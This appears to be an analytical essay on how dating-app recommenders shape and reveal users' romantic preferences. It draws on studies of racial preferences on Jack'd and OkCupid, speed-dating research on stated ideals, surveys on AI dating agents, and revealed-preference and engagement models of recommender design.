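Suppose an app shows a user 90 people of type X and 10 of type Y, and he likes a third of each. His likes go to 30 Xs and about 3 Ys, which looks like a strong taste for X, though he was equally keen on both. A recommender that learned from the raw counts would show him even more Xs, as in the simulated feedback loops described earlier.

Dividing likes by profiles shown corrects the mistake in this simple case, provided the log records everyone he saw. In practice, like rates can also mislead, because the app didn't pick the ten Ys at random. He might like only a fifth of all the Ys in his city but about a third of the ten that the app ranked highest and showed him. The equal rates would then hide a real preference for X. Ten profiles also give only a rough estimate. If he likes 3 of them, his true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 65%.

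Changes over time are even harder to interpret. If he likes half the Xs a month later, the app may have become better at choosing Xs for him. He may also have seen 90 Xs because he already liked them, in which case the exposure was partly a result of his taste, even if it later strengthened that taste.

A platform could partly solve this problem by filling a few places in each list at random and analysing only the likes for those profiles. This would fairly estimate whom a user chooses at a given time, though it couldn't separate a taste effect from a belief effect.

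### Stated and clicked preferences on Jack'd

The same problem arises when researchers compare what people say with what they do. Chan, Cassidy and Rosenberger (2021), in *Mobile Dating Apps and Racial Preferencing Insights*, studied Jack'd, a dating app for gay men. Users can press an "interested" button on another man's profile, and paying members can see the racial breakdown of the men each user has chosen. The researchers collected these figures in Los Angeles and Sydney on one day in November 2018, along with what users had written about race in their profiles.

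The study began with 5,856 users but kept only the 705 in central Los Angeles and the 463 in central Sydney. According to the paper, a man who logs in from Koreatown in Los Angeles will see mostly Asian faces. If he chooses only Asian men, he may prefer them or he may have had no other choice.

Few users wrote about race in their profiles. In Los Angeles 6.2% stated a preference for some group, as did 8.2% in Sydney, and only three men in the two cities said they ruled a group out. But in Los Angeles, Asian men gave 52% of their clicks to other Asian men and 5% to Black men, while Black men gave 46% to other Black men. Chan and colleagues conclude that racial preferences affect behaviour even when profiles don't mention them.

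Limiting the study to city centres made the choice of men wider, but it didn't make it equal. The Sydney figures show why this matters:

| Race of the men chosen | Share of users studied | Share of Asian men's clicks | Share of White men's clicks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 62.4% | 61.6% | 82.5% |
| White | 21.4% | 23.3% | 3.0% |
| Everyone else | 16.2% | 15.1% | 14.4% |

Asian men's clicks in Sydney match the racial mix of users almost exactly, so they could have produced these figures by ignoring race, although the paper describes them as most interested in other Asian men. White men's clicks differ greatly from the mix, so exposure is a much less likely explanation for them. The men's written preferences are consistent with this, since 18 of the 99 White men in Sydney stated a preference for Asian men, compared with 13 of the 289 Asian men.

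Even this comparison is rough, because the men near the city centre on one day weren't necessarily the ones each user had seen, and some clicks may date from months earlier in another suburb. The same caution applies to 16 men in Los Angeles who wrote that they were open to any race but gave 36% of their clicks to Black men and 9% to White men. The researchers take these shares as a hint of preferences that the men weren't aware of. But Black men were 26% of the users studied and White men 14%, and 16 people are too few to say whether the remaining difference is real.

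Records from another gay dating app also show large differences between cities. *Interaction Patterns of Men Who Have Sex With Men* measured how strongly users in seven American metropolitan areas tended to start chats with men of their own race, on a scale where 0 means no such tendency and 1 means complete separation. The figure was 0.02 in Birmingham and 0.31 in Los Angeles. In Birmingham and Tampa, men of every race tended to start chats with Black men. Users' tastes may differ between cities, but the mix of men nearby also differs.

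### Replying across racial lines on OkCupid

Message records can show how the same people's behavior changes over time, which the Jack'd figures could not. Kiderra's *Race and Romance, Online* describes a study in which the sociologist Kevin Lewis used such records to follow 126,134 American OkCupid users for two and a half months. He looked only at the first message and first reply between men and women who had each chosen a single racial category. Most people wrote to members of their own race, but after replying to someone of another race, they became more likely to send first messages to people of other races.

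Lewis told KPBS (2013) that this openness extended to other people from the same racial background as the sender. Global Dating Insights' *Racial barriers in online dating are breakable* (2013) puts the increase in interracial exchanges at 115%. The increase lasted about a week.

Lewis attributes this to what he calls pre-emptive discrimination. People don't write to those of other races because they expect to be turned down. A message from someone of another race proves that expectation wrong, and they become willing to try. This is a belief effect, like the one in the heart-icon trial.

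Two details support Lewis. According to *Online dating study shows racial prejudices can be easily altered* (2013), users were as likely to answer a message from someone of another race as one from someone of their own. If people avoided writing to people of other races mainly because they found them unattractive, we would expect them to ignore more of those messages. Users' behaviour also changed most when they first heard from someone of another race, which is when they would learn most about their chances.

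The short duration is less informative, because a change in beliefs about replies and a change in attraction could fade equally fast. Lewis suggests that ordinary experience soon overwhelms the new optimism, which could happen if the next few messages went unanswered. A researcher could check whether people who got answers stayed open to the group for longer, but getting answers might also make the group more attractive to them.

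The increase could have other explanations. Lewis didn't assign the messages or the replies, so people who answered may already have been in a more adventurous mood that week. If OkCupid reacted to a reply by showing the user more people of that race, part of the increase could also be a menu effect. The data wouldn't show this, because they included only the sender, receiver and time of each message. A revised belief about who would reply seems more likely than a change in taste, but Lewis's data aren't enough to tell which occurred.

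### Online dating and interracial marriage

Many first messages don't lead to a relationship, so marriage records can help show whether dating apps affect whom people end up with. *The Rise of Online Dating and Heterogamous Marriages* (Hwang, de Paula and Yang, 2026), a working paper from the Institute for Fiscal Studies, covers 766,074 American household heads who married between 2008 and 2018, 87.7% of whom had a spouse of the same race.

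The researchers used how often people searched for the names of 11 dating platforms to estimate each platform's popularity by state and year. They then tested whether same-race marriage fell faster where a platform's popularity rose faster. The comparison removes fixed differences between states and changes common to the whole country. It also adjusts for each state's population, trends and racial attitudes.

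In the main estimates, four platforms showed a statistically detectable link with same-race marriage:

| Platform | Change in same-race marriages when popularity rises by one standard deviation | Race filter |
|---|---|---|
| Tinder | −0.9 percentage points | None |
| eHarmony | −0.4 points | Paying users only |
| Match.com | +0.5 points | Paying users only |
| Zoosk | +0.5 points | Yes |

The Tinder estimate is the largest but not the most certain. It is significant only at the 10% level when the analysis includes all 11 platforms, and at the 5% level when it includes Tinder alone. Hwang and colleagues note that it equals nearly 30% of the three-point fall in same-race marriage over the period. That figure compares the effect of a one-standard-deviation increase in Tinder's popularity with the whole decline, so it doesn't mean that Tinder caused 30% of the decline. Tinder's share would depend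 on how much its popularity rose.

Filters might explain part of the pattern, since Tinder doesn't let users filter by race and its popularity was associated with more interracial marriage. But eHarmony's popularity was also associated with more interracial marriage, and eHarmony does offer a race filter. The researchers also checked the filters in 2022, several years after the last of these marriages. They suggest that differences in who joins each platform also matter.

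Marriage records don't show who used an app or what they wanted, so the researchers also surveyed 1,986 Black and White Americans aged 31 to 51 about their preferences, filters and every serious relationship. For people with at least two such relationships, the researchers could compare a partner the person met online with one they met elsewhere. This removes the influence of anything about the person that stays constant.

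In densely populated states, people's partners were about 9 percentage points less likely to be of their own race if they had met online rather than offline, a result significant only at the 10% level. The difference disappeared for people whose preference for their own race was one standard deviation above average. Using a race filter made no detectable difference in those states.

In sparsely populated states, the filter did seem to matter. People with strong same-race preferences who had used it were more likely to have a same-race partner when they met online, while people with equally strong preferences who had not used it were not. Hwang and colleagues suggest that people in these states use the filter because suitable same-race partners are harder to find offline. If so, the filter produces a menu effect that users have chosen, since it changes whom they meet to suit a preference they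 already had.

This finding rests on 425 relationships among 195 people. The key estimate is 33 points, with a margin of error that runs from about 2 to 64. Respondents reported whether they had ever used a race filter, but not whether they used it to find a particular partner or which races they selected. They reported their preferences in 2022, after most of the relationships had begun. A happy marriage to someone of the same race may lead a person to say that same-race couples last longer, so the preference that supposedly explains the choice could partly be a result of it.

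Hwang, de Paula and Yang were more confident in the earlier version of the paper, *The Rise of Online Dating and Heterogamous Marriages* (2025). They put the Tinder effect at 1 point and said that their design identified the causal impact of dating platforms. In 2026 they added the controls for racial attitudes and described searches as a measure of public attention, not of use. They also explained that a causal reading requires an assumption they can't test, that states where Tinder became popular would have responded to it in the same way as states where it didn't. The race-filter result for sparsely populated states is also newer than the 2025 version, in which they reported no significant effects there and thought that low use of the platforms was the likely reason.

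None of this shows that Tinder made anybody more attracted to people of other races. An app that introduces strangers can increase interracial marriage simply because users meet more people from outside their own circles.

Research on schools comes closer to separating a change in attitudes from a change in opportunity. *More than Just Friends* (2024) found that a rise from 8% to 10% in the share of Black students of the same sex as the student in a school cohort raised the student's probability of dating a Black person as an adult by about 0.6 percentage points, or 13% of the average. For heterosexual students, these classmates weren't possible partners, though they could introduce people who were. Survey answers about racial attitudes also shifted, and the researchers conclude that changed preferences or attitudes are the most likely mechanism.

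The school results are better evidence that exposure has a lasting effect on attraction than the dating logs are. But the students shared a school and could easily become friends, while a dating app mostly provides photographs and a few lines of text. The school results make it more plausible that exposure can change what people want in a partner, but they don't show whether seeing a list of profiles is enough.

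## What daters report about their wants and about the algorithm

Researchers can also ask daters what they want in a partner and whether an app has changed that. The answers are useful only if people know what they want. Psychologists have tested whether they do by recording what people say they want and then seeing whom they like in person.

### Stated ideals at a speed-dating event

For *Sex Differences in Mate Preferences Revisited*, Eastwick and Finkel (2007) invited 163 Northwestern University students to speed-dating events. About a week or two beforehand, the students rated how important various qualities were in an ideal partner and how much they would matter in choosing whom to see again. The researchers grouped the qualities into looks, earning prospects and personability, which included being friendly and trustworthy. Each student then went on 9 to 13 four-minute dates and rated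 every partner straight afterwards.

As in earlier surveys, men rated looks as more important than women did (d = 0.55), and women put more weight on earning prospects (d = 0.35). These differences disappeared when the students met real people. The correlation between finding a date good-looking and being interested in them was 0.43 for men and 0.46 for women, where 0 means no link and 1 a perfect one. For earning prospects, it was 0.19 for men and 0.16 for women. Men and women also responded alike to 143 other people they were interested in and had typically known for about six months.

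Eastwick and Finkel then looked at individuals. If Daichi says looks matter a great deal to him, his interest in his dates should depend more on their looks than the interest of a man who says looks matter little. The researchers tested this with 72 correlations, covering the three groups of qualities and several ways of measuring stated preferences and interest. Three were statistically significant, two positive and one negative. Chance alone would produce three or four significant results in 72 tests.

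The students' ideals barely predicted their reactions to their dates, even though both were fairly consistent. Their ideals for a partner's earning prospects correlated at 0.53 with the ideals they gave a month later, and students who desired the dates they found good-looking also tended to feel chemistry with them.

Eastwick and Finkel found no sign that fear of rejection was hiding a link between students' stated preferences and whom they liked, though it seems to hide one on apps. Students liked dates more the higher they rated them, even when the date was more desirable than they were. The researchers suggest instead that people describe their preferences using plausible theories about what they ought to like, an idea they take from Nisbett and Wilson. People also fill in questionnaires when they are calm, and may not foresee what will appeal to them when they are attracted to someone.

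The study was too small to rule out a modest match between students' stated preferences and their reactions to dates. Each student had about a dozen dates, so the researchers could measure those reactions only roughly, which weakens any correlation. Students' stated preference for personable partners had a correlation of 0.05 with their saying yes to personable dates. With 163 people, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.10 to 0.20.

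Four-minute dates are also very short, but longer ones don't seem to solve the problem. *Speed-Dating and Simulation Data Explain the Discrepancy* (Zhao, Sidari and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2020 experiment by Sparks and others in which 138 people went on hour-long blind dates. Participants rated their date on the qualities they valued most and on the qualities that another participant valued most. Their ratings on their own preferred qualities predicted their attraction no better than their ratings on the other participant's.

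### Predicting who will like whom

People may be poor at describing what they want and still be predictable. Joel, Eastwick and Finkel tested this in *Is Romantic Desire Predictable?* (2017), using data from the same 163 students and from 187 others who attended events two years later. Before the dates, the students spent 30 minutes answering questions about their personality, values, ideals and much else, which produced 182 measures for the first group and 112 for the second. The researchers analyzed these with random forests, a machine-learning method that combines thousands of decision trees and can find predictive combinations of traits without anyone specifying them in advance.

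The researchers split each person's desire for a date into three parts. Suppose the average rating at an event is 5 out of 9. Daichi gives his dates 6 on average, so he is 1 point keener than the average dater. Rina gets 5.5 on average, so she is half a point more desired than average. We would therefore expect him to give Rina 6.5. If he gives her 8, the extra 1.5 points are his particular desire for her.

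| Part of desire | Share of all variation in desire | How much of this part the questionnaires predicted |
|---|---|---|
| How much someone desires people in general | 12–14% | 5–18% |
| How much people in general desire someone | 23–26% | 18–27% |
| Particular desire for one person | 31–36% | −5% to 1% |

The questionnaires could partly predict who would be choosy and who would be popular, but not who would especially like whom, which is what matching services usually claim to know. When Joel and colleagues trained their models on one group and tested them on another, the predictions of who would especially like whom correlated with the real ratings at −0.06 for men and 0.02 for women.

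Random forests did find a pattern when they used the students' reports on each date. They explained 16–29% of the variation in particular desire, and the best predictor was a feeling of chemistry. This isn't a forecast, because the students rated chemistry and desire on the same form, minutes after meeting.

Joel and colleagues acknowledge that their students were alike in ways that matter for dating. Almost all were about 20, so the models couldn't learn that 20-year-olds seldom want to date 40-year-olds. Desire for a particular person might also depend on a great many tiny effects, which would take many thousands of people to detect. The study also offers little evidence about whether two people would be happy together years later.

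It also didn't test the method that apps mainly use. CoupLink learns from past likes, which may contain information that people can't put into a questionnaire. But a like is only a response to a profile. An app could accurately predict whether Daichi will like Mio's profile, but not whether he will want to see her again after an hour in a café.

### One quality at a time or the whole pattern

The largest test found slightly more support for stated preferences. In *A Worldwide Test of the Predictive Validity of Ideal Partner Preference Matching*, Eastwick, Sparks and colleagues (2024) surveyed 10,358 people in 43 countries, some with partners and some single. Matching a person's ideals had an average effect of only 0.04 when the researchers took one quality at a time, but 0.19 when they combined 35 qualities. At 0.19, a person who fit someone's ideals one standard deviation better was rated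 about a fifth of a standard deviation higher.

To combine the qualities, the researchers compared the shape of a person's ideals with the shape of a partner's qualities. The invented numbers below show how this works for Daichi, on a scale from 1 to 9:

| Quality | Most people's ideal | Daichi's ideal | Average partner | Rina | Mio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kind | 8 | 8 | 6 | 6 | 7 |
| Funny | 7 | 9 | 6 | 8 | 5 |
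| Ambitious | 5 | 4 | 6 | 5 | 7 |

Subtracting the averages shows what is unusual about each person. Daichi cares 2 points more than the average person about humour and 1 point less about ambition. Rina is 2 points funnier than the average partner and 1 point less ambitious, so the correlation between his ideals and her qualities is 1, while for Mio it is −0.94.

Even after this correction, a partner may score well partly because they have qualities that people in general want. When Eastwick and colleagues also accounted for this, the effect fell from 0.19 to 0.11.

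These effects are small. Suppose Rina fits Daichi's ideals one standard deviation better than Mio does. If the relationship in the survey also held among the women he meets, he would rate Rina above Mio about 55% of the time, or 53% using the lower figure. A platform making millions of recommendations might benefit from that edge, but Daichi would learn little about either woman from it.

The participants, especially the women, also underestimated how much looks mattered to them. Women overestimated how much they cared about a partner's earning potential, while men underestimated it.

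Researchers disagree about whether stated preferences fail to predict attraction or predict it modestly, and part of the disagreement is about arithmetic. Zhao and colleagues simulated speed-daters who followed their stated preferences exactly and gave weight to several unrelated qualities. They measured how much more a quality affected attraction when a person said it mattered more. This effect was 0.21 when attraction depended on two qualities, but only 0.023 when it depended on 25, because each quality had little influence on overall attraction. An average effect of 0.04 for single qualities is therefore poor evidence that people ignore their ideals.

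Small effects can also add up. Thirty-five independent effects of 0.04 would combine to about 0.24 (0.04 × √35). Real qualities overlap, so 0.19 for the whole pattern is roughly what we would expect. But the simulation doesn't explain why the whole pattern predicts so little. If people followed their stated ideals, a good measure of all the important qualities should predict attraction strongly.

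Zhao and colleagues also analysed real speed-dates among 1,145 Australian students, a much larger sample than Eastwick and Finkel's. They found a small but significant match for four of nine qualities: kindness, intelligence, confidence and creativity. Even this small match may be overstated, because the students described their ideals after their dates. Someone who had just met a confident and attractive person might have decided that confidence was important.

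The researchers were more sceptical of formulas that combine qualities. They tried several on a smaller group of 561 students, then shuffled the preferences so that a student's wish for intelligence might be paired with a date's looks. One formula had seemed to predict attraction very well, with an effect of 0.66, but about half of the shuffled versions did at least as well. Its result therefore mostly reflected that students liked dates with good qualities.

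The pattern measure with the averages subtracted passed this test. Its effects were only 0.07 to 0.08, but at most 0.2% of the shuffled versions matched them. But the measure no longer added anything significant once Zhao and colleagues adjusted for every preference and rating separately, and they concluded that the apparent match was a statistical artefact. Their conclusion seems too strong for this measure, because 561 people may be too few to detect what remains of such a small effect.

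A speed-dating event can also hide a preference if the people there are too alike. Li, Yong and colleagues argue in *Mate preferences do predict attraction and choices in the early stages* that stated preferences predict early choices. Zhao and colleagues report that Li's team arranged for students to meet people who were low or middling in looks or social status, and found that stated preferences then matched attraction. Ordinary events for students and professionals may include few people at the low end, according to ASU News' *Do men and women really look for different things*. If Daichi's real requirement is that a partner shouldn't be unkind, his choices at an event where all the women are kind won't reveal it.

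Daters' stated ideals seem to predict attraction, but only weakly. They are probably more useful for predicting whom someone will rule out than for choosing among the people who are left.

### What users notice about recommendations

People may notice what an app is doing even if they struggle to say what attracts them. In *Constructing intimacy in algorithm mediated online dating*, Ji (2026) interviewed 27 Chinese adults born in the 1990s who had used matchmaking apps. Several had noticed that their recommendations were becoming more alike. One teacher had assumed that everybody saw the same people, then realised that the app seemed to have inferred her type. A man in logistics found the recommendations accurate and useful because he met few women in daily life, but the app kept showing him similar women.

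Some daters tried to change which profiles they saw. A software engineer in Hangzhou sometimes clicked on women unlike his usual type because the app was becoming too predictable. Another user liked different types to find out whether his recommendations would change. *Delegation Asymmetry in Agentic Recommender Systems* (Leshchikova, Zaytsev and colleagues, 2026) notes that earlier research found similar behaviour, with users forming their own theories of how dating algorithms work and devising strategies to counter what they think the platform's goals are.

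These strategies make likes harder to interpret. If the engineer clicks on ten women to confuse the app, it logs ten clicks that suggest his taste has changed when it hasn't. The app may then show him more women like them, as he intended, but it has no record of why he wanted this.

Others described unease. A teacher in Taiyuan told Ji, "Sometimes I feel like I'm not the one making the choices," but she was afraid of missing opportunities if she stopped. Another woman deleted her app for a while because she felt she was looking at options instead of people. She said she would trust her own feelings after a conversation more than a high match score. But one woman whose family was pressing her to find a partner was glad to have the platform select candidates for her.

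Most of the answers Ji quotes are about whom the app showed people and how they used it, and few suggest that anyone came to want a different kind of partner. The clearest reports of a changed attitude involve settling down. The man in logistics used to stop scrolling when he found someone interesting, but later kept thinking that the next person might be better. Another man had the same thought even after meeting someone he really liked.

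The interviews also show many other influences on what daters want. One woman first checks whether a man works in the public sector, because her family wants her to marry somebody with a stable job. A man born in 1992 felt that the app assumed he should look for younger women. If he starts to prefer them, the app may be partly responsible, but so may relatives and friends who assume the same thing and would have told him so even without the app.

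Users' theories about an algorithm can affect their dates whether or not the theories are true. The communication researcher Liesel Sharabi surveyed people twice to study belief in matching algorithms and first dates. This method can show whether the belief came before the date, but not whether it made the date go better, since an optimistic person may both trust the algorithm and enjoy more first dates. OkCupid's false scores are better suited to testing that effect because the company chose what users would believe.

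### What users would accept from an AI agent

Surveys are a more direct way to learn what people would agree to. Dating companies have begun developing AI agents that chat with matches for users. Leshchikova and colleagues analysed a survey in which 2,617 people on the dating platform Fledge.Love looked at mock-ups of such an agent in late 2025. The questions covered both using an agent and receiving messages from someone else's.

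People were much more willing to use their own agent than to talk to someone else's. On average, a person had an estimated 38% chance of fully endorsing the use of their own agent and a 12% chance of fully endorsing a conversation with someone else's. In their individual answers, 40.7% of people were more willing to use an agent than to talk to one, only 2.1% were more willing to talk to one than to use one, and 36.1% rejected both.

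If the platform paired users at random, only about 4% of contacts would be between a sender who clearly wanted to use an agent and a recipient who clearly wanted to talk to it. Counting each "might" as half a yes raises this to 13%. So a company that asked people only whether they would want to use an agent would badly overestimate how welcome the agent's messages would be.

Women were less willing than men in both roles. People whose matches rarely led to conversations were more willing, as were those who felt bad about stalled matches. The two main questions were worded differently, which may explain some of the gap, and people don't always do what they say they will in a survey. Someone who objects to talking to an agent might also talk to one without realising it.

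A companion survey of 2,894 users found more enthusiasm for AI that doesn't take part in the conversation. About 80% of those who gave a rating were interested in an AI-written description of how they and a match might get on as a couple. A flattering description could produce a belief effect, much as a false match score does. The survey doesn't show whether people would still want the feature if they knew it might influence how they felt about the match.

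### Influence that nobody notices

People can report that an app influenced them only if they have some idea of what they would have wanted without it. Daichi can notice that his list contains many hikers, but he can't remember seeing a different list, so he has nothing to compare his present taste with. If he now finds hikers attractive, he will probably say it's because he likes active women, which may be true.

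The experiments described earlier give reasons to distrust such explanations. Some men in Ma and Gajos's study said that race hadn't mattered. Their answers alone would have revealed neither their slight bias nor the effect of the layout. Eastwick and Finkel cite a similar finding from ordinary life, that people had virtually no insight into how the amount they slept affected their moods.

Users can also blame an algorithm for things it didn't do. One woman told Ji that when a man read her message and didn't reply, she wondered whether he wasn't interested or the app had stopped promoting her messages. Someone might keep seeing similar profiles because the app has learned to show them or because few other people are nearby. Interviews can show that people feel steered, and that feeling matters even if they are wrong about the cause.

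### Wants that form on meeting someone

The speed-dating results suggest that Daichi may have no settled preference about Rina until he meets her, and that his desire for her may develop between the two of them. In that case, he doesn't bring the preference to the app for a good recommender to discover or a bad one to corrupt. In Joel and colleagues' study, nobody could predict the largest part of desire beforehand, and that part went with a sense of chemistry that two people can have only after they meet.

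Research on couples fits this idea. Zhao and colleagues cite evidence that people lowered their stated ideals when a partner fell short of them. For example, a man who starts seeing a woman who isn't ambitious might decide that ambition matters less than he thought. Such changes probably don't explain the whole match between ideals and partners, because Eastwick and colleagues found effects of a similar size among people who had described their ideals before their relationship began.

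But failing to predict a want doesn't prove that it didn't exist. Joel and colleagues think desire is less like a chemical reaction, which follows predictably from its ingredients, than like an earthquake. Earthquakes have causes that exist long beforehand, even if nobody can measure them well enough to forecast one. Daichi may always have been disposed to fall for someone who tells stories the way Rina does, even if he didn't know it and no questionnaire covered it. Such a disposition could exist before they met without being a preference that he could state or that an app could infer from his likes.

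This is a problem for the formal models. If Daichi had no particular attitude to Rina when he joined, his initial preferences give her a score based only on general qualities, such as her age or sense of humour, and those predict his attraction poorly. The designer would have to guess the rest.

The recommender's influence wouldn't be harmless even if a dater had no settled preference. If Daichi could have fallen for any of several women, the app that decides which of them he meets has a large effect on whom he ends up wanting, although it never overrides a want he already had. Here the menu effect influences which wants he forms as well as which choices he makes.

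Attraction to a particular person is only part of what people want. Someone may also want children, accept only a partner of the same faith, or refuse to date smokers. These values and limits can stay the same through a dozen first dates. Speed-dating studies hardly test them, because their participants are single heterosexual students of about the same age, most of whom aren't deciding whether to have children with the people they meet.

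A limit can also be real without predicting attraction. Daichi might be strongly attracted to a woman who never wants children and still be right to turn her down, because his limit concerns the life he wants to lead. Eastwick and Finkel's results give no reason to think he is mistaken about that.

Some limits, however, will turn out to be guesses about attraction. A man who filters for women under 30 may believe he could never want someone older, and the evidence suggests that people are often wrong about such things. The app receives the same filter whether his limit is firm or a guess, and the filter hides the older women he might find attractive.

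## Revealed preference as the standard

Under a revealed-preference standard, a dating app serves Daichi well if it shows him the kind of people he chooses. Most recommenders already work roughly this way, for good reasons.

### The case for trusting choices

Choosing somebody demands more of a person than ticking a box in a questionnaire. When Daichi writes to Rina, he puts in time and risks getting no answer, and if they meet, he gives up an evening. A man who says he wants an ambitious partner but never writes to one may only be describing what he thinks he ought to want. The speed-dating research gives this suspicion some support, because people's stated ideals predicted their attraction only weakly.

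People give up much more for some choices than for others, though. Match Group's *Form 10-K*, the company's annual report for 2025, explains that Tinder limits how many likes free users can give and sells subscribers an unlimited number. A free user who likes Mio has one fewer like left for everyone else, while a subscriber gives up only a fraction of a second, so a subscriber's like is weaker evidence of interest.

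Following users' choices also keeps designers from imposing their own ideals. If a designer thought that Daichi pays too much attention to photos and corrected for it in the ranking, the designer would be overruling him on a question that most adults expect to settle for themselves.

Finally, platforms already have data on revealed preferences. They record every like, but as Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) point out in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, they have little or no data on how much good their service does anyone. Well-meaning outsiders would also have only users' behaviour to go on, for example if they built a browser plug-in that re-ranked a site purely for the user's benefit.

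### Samuelson's consistency condition

The idea of revealed preference comes from the economist Paul Samuelson, who proposed in 1938 that the theory of consumer demand should rest on what people buy. Economists had explained demand by utility, the unobservable satisfaction that people got from goods. Samuelson showed that much of the theory could be derived without utility, as long as people's purchases were consistent.

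His condition, now known as the weak axiom of revealed preference, concerns two baskets of goods, *x* and *y*. At prices *p*, basket *x* costs *p*·*x*. Suppose a shopper buys *x* at those prices when *y* would have cost no more (*p*·*y* ≤ *p*·*x*). If she buys *y* on another day, at prices *q*, the condition requires that *x* cost more than *y* that day (*q*·*x* > *q*·*y*). She has revealed that she prefers *x*, so she should buy *y* only when she can't afford *x*. In 1950 Hendrik Houthakker extended the condition to longer chains of purchases. Someone who meets the stronger version behaves as if they had ranked every basket and always bought the best one within their budget.

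Dating profiles have no prices, but the same condition applies to lists. If Daichi picks Rina from a list that includes Mio, he shouldn't pick Mio from another list that includes Rina.

Likes fit this theory badly because Daichi can like both Rina and Mio, or neither. Liking Rina shows only that she was above whatever threshold he was using that day, not that he prefers her to Mio, and Rios and colleagues found that people like fewer profiles after they have had matches. Exclusive choices, such as whom to meet on Friday or whether to stop seeing other people, fit better, but an app observes far fewer of them.

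### Coffee Meets Bagel and "no preference"

In January 2016 BuzzFeed News reported on an Arab woman who used Coffee Meets Bagel, the app in Nader's example, which at the time suggested one date a day to each user. She had entered her own ethnicity and selected "no preference" for her dates' ethnicity. All the men the app suggested appeared, from their names and photos, to be Arab or Muslim. She had expected more variety and complained to customer service.

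The company replied that it took "no preference" to mean that she didn't care about ethnicity, even if every suggestion came from the same group. It therefore sent her men who strongly preferred women of her ethnicity. It also believed that users who chose "no preference" tended to prefer their own group anyway. Dawoon Kang, one of the founders, denied that the app was accusing anyone of secret racism. When the app had little data on a user, she said, it used data about other people to maximise that user's "connection rate" until it had more.

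Supply and demand strengthened the pattern. Arab women were a minority on the app, so if some men asked to see only Arab women, the app would send them as many as it could, including women who had stated no such preference. But users from larger groups had similar complaints. One woman who had spent almost three months on the app asked why she was getting only Asian men, and some people told BuzzFeed News that they had quit for this reason.

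The company was right that it needed some starting assumption about new users, and that a date requires interest on both sides. Its literal reading of "no preference" also makes sense for any single suggestion, since a woman who would be equally happy to meet any of ten men has no reason to mind which one the company suggests on a given day. She could still want variety over a month, just as someone who likes ramen and curry equally may not want ramen every night. The form asked about individual men, so her answer didn't cover the series of suggestions she complained about.

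The users had the stronger argument about evidence. The woman had made few choices, and none between men of different ethnicities, so under Samuelson's theory she had revealed no preference about ethnicity. Coffee Meets Bagel had replaced her stated preference with a prediction based on other users.

Such a forecast can be right on average and still be slow to correct when it is wrong about a particular user. Suppose that 70% of women who select "no preference" like 40% of the men from their own group and 20% of other men, while for the remaining 30% of women the figures are reversed. The average like rate is then 34% for men from their own group and 26% for others, so an app that maximises connections sends a new user men from her own group. If she belongs to the 30%, she will like about two of the first ten instead of four, and the app may classify her as choosy. Sending five men from her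 own group and five others would lower the average number of likes only from 3.4 to 3.0, and it would give the app some evidence of which men she prefers.

Other platforms may override stated preferences even sooner. Luiz Pizzato, a former algorithm scientist at OkCupid, told the Australian broadcaster SBS that three interactions were enough for the algorithm to ignore what users said they wanted. Three interactions are weak evidence of a preference. If 80% of the profiles a woman sees come from her own racial group and she pays no attention to race, there is still a 51% chance that her first three likes will all go to that group (0.8³).

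### How other options affect a choice

Coffee Meets Bagel's users objected to not being shown certain people. Adding someone to a list can also change how a user chooses among the people already on it, which is a problem for any method that infers a ranking from choices.

*Welfare-Optimized Recommender Systems* (2022) proposes a recommender that uses prices and a model of users' choices to maximise users' welfare instead of clicks. It relies on an assumption from the psychologist Duncan Luce called independence from irrelevant alternatives, which holds that the odds of choosing one option over another don't depend on what else is available.

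Suppose Daichi is equally likely to ask out Rina, a climbing instructor, or Mio, a pianist. Then Yuka, another climbing instructor very similar to Rina, appears on the list. Luce's assumption implies that Rina and Mio remain equally likely, so each woman should now have a one-third chance. More plausibly, Yuka would draw his attention mainly from Rina, leaving Mio at 50% and the two climbers at 25% each. An app that relied on Luce's assumption would then infer that he liked Mio twice as much as Rina, though his attitude to both women has not changed.

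The paper acknowledges that the assumption may fail and suggests borrowing from nested models, in which Daichi would first choose between a pianist and a climber and then, if he chose a climber, decide which one. That would help if the designer grouped the women as Daichi does. It wouldn't deal with the laboratory effects described earlier, in which people's choices changed with the attractiveness of the previous face or the position of the photo.

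A defender of revealed preference can reply that these are problems of measurement. An app can vary its lists at random, estimate how each arrangement affects people's choices, and subtract that effect. This reply works if Daichi has a stable preference that some lists distort. But if he chooses Rina from one reasonable list and Mio from another, and has no settled view about either, perhaps no arrangement would reveal what he really wants.

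### People who choose what they don't want

Even measuring choices perfectly wouldn't be enough if people regret them. Kleinberg and colleagues give the example of a party guest who absent-mindedly eats nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The host could conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, while the guest is hoping somebody will take it away.

Kleinberg and colleagues turn this into a model with two selves. System 1 is impulsive and reacts only to the item in front of it. System 2 thinks ahead, and Kleinberg and colleagues treat its preferences as the person's real ones. They wrote the model for media such as videos and posts, but it can also describe an evening of browsing profiles. It has four quantities:

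- *v̄* is the average value to System 2 of each profile, for as long as it remains interested.
- *W* is the value of what Daichi could otherwise do with the time.
- *q* is the chance, after each profile, that System 2 is still interested.
- *p* is the chance that a profile appeals to System 1, in which case he moves on to the next one without thinking.

The session has two phases. In the first, which lasts 1/(1 − *q*) profiles on average, Daichi gains *v̄* − *W* per profile. System 2 then wants to stop, but he can't leave until a profile fails to tempt System 1. This second phase lasts *p*/(1 − *p*) profiles on average and costs him *W* each time. The expected totals are:

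net value = (*v̄* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

profiles viewed = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

If the net value would be negative, System 2 foresees this and he doesn't open the app. The table uses *v̄* = 2, *W* = 1 and *q* = 0.8:

| Chance that a profile tempts System 1 (*p*) | Profiles viewed | Net value to Daichi |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.75 | 8 | 2 |
| 0.83 | 10 | 0 |
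| 0.9 | 0 (he stays away) | 0 |

As the profiles become more tempting, he looks at more of them and gets less out of it. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when a platform can vary only *p*, the value that produces the longest sessions leaves the user with no net benefit. Slightly beyond that value he quits, even though every measure of his activity had been rising until then.

Long sessions can also be a good sign. If the app improved its profiles so that *q* rose to 0.9, with *p* at 0, Daichi would again view ten profiles, but his net value would be 10 instead of 0. The platform can't tell these two evenings apart by their length.

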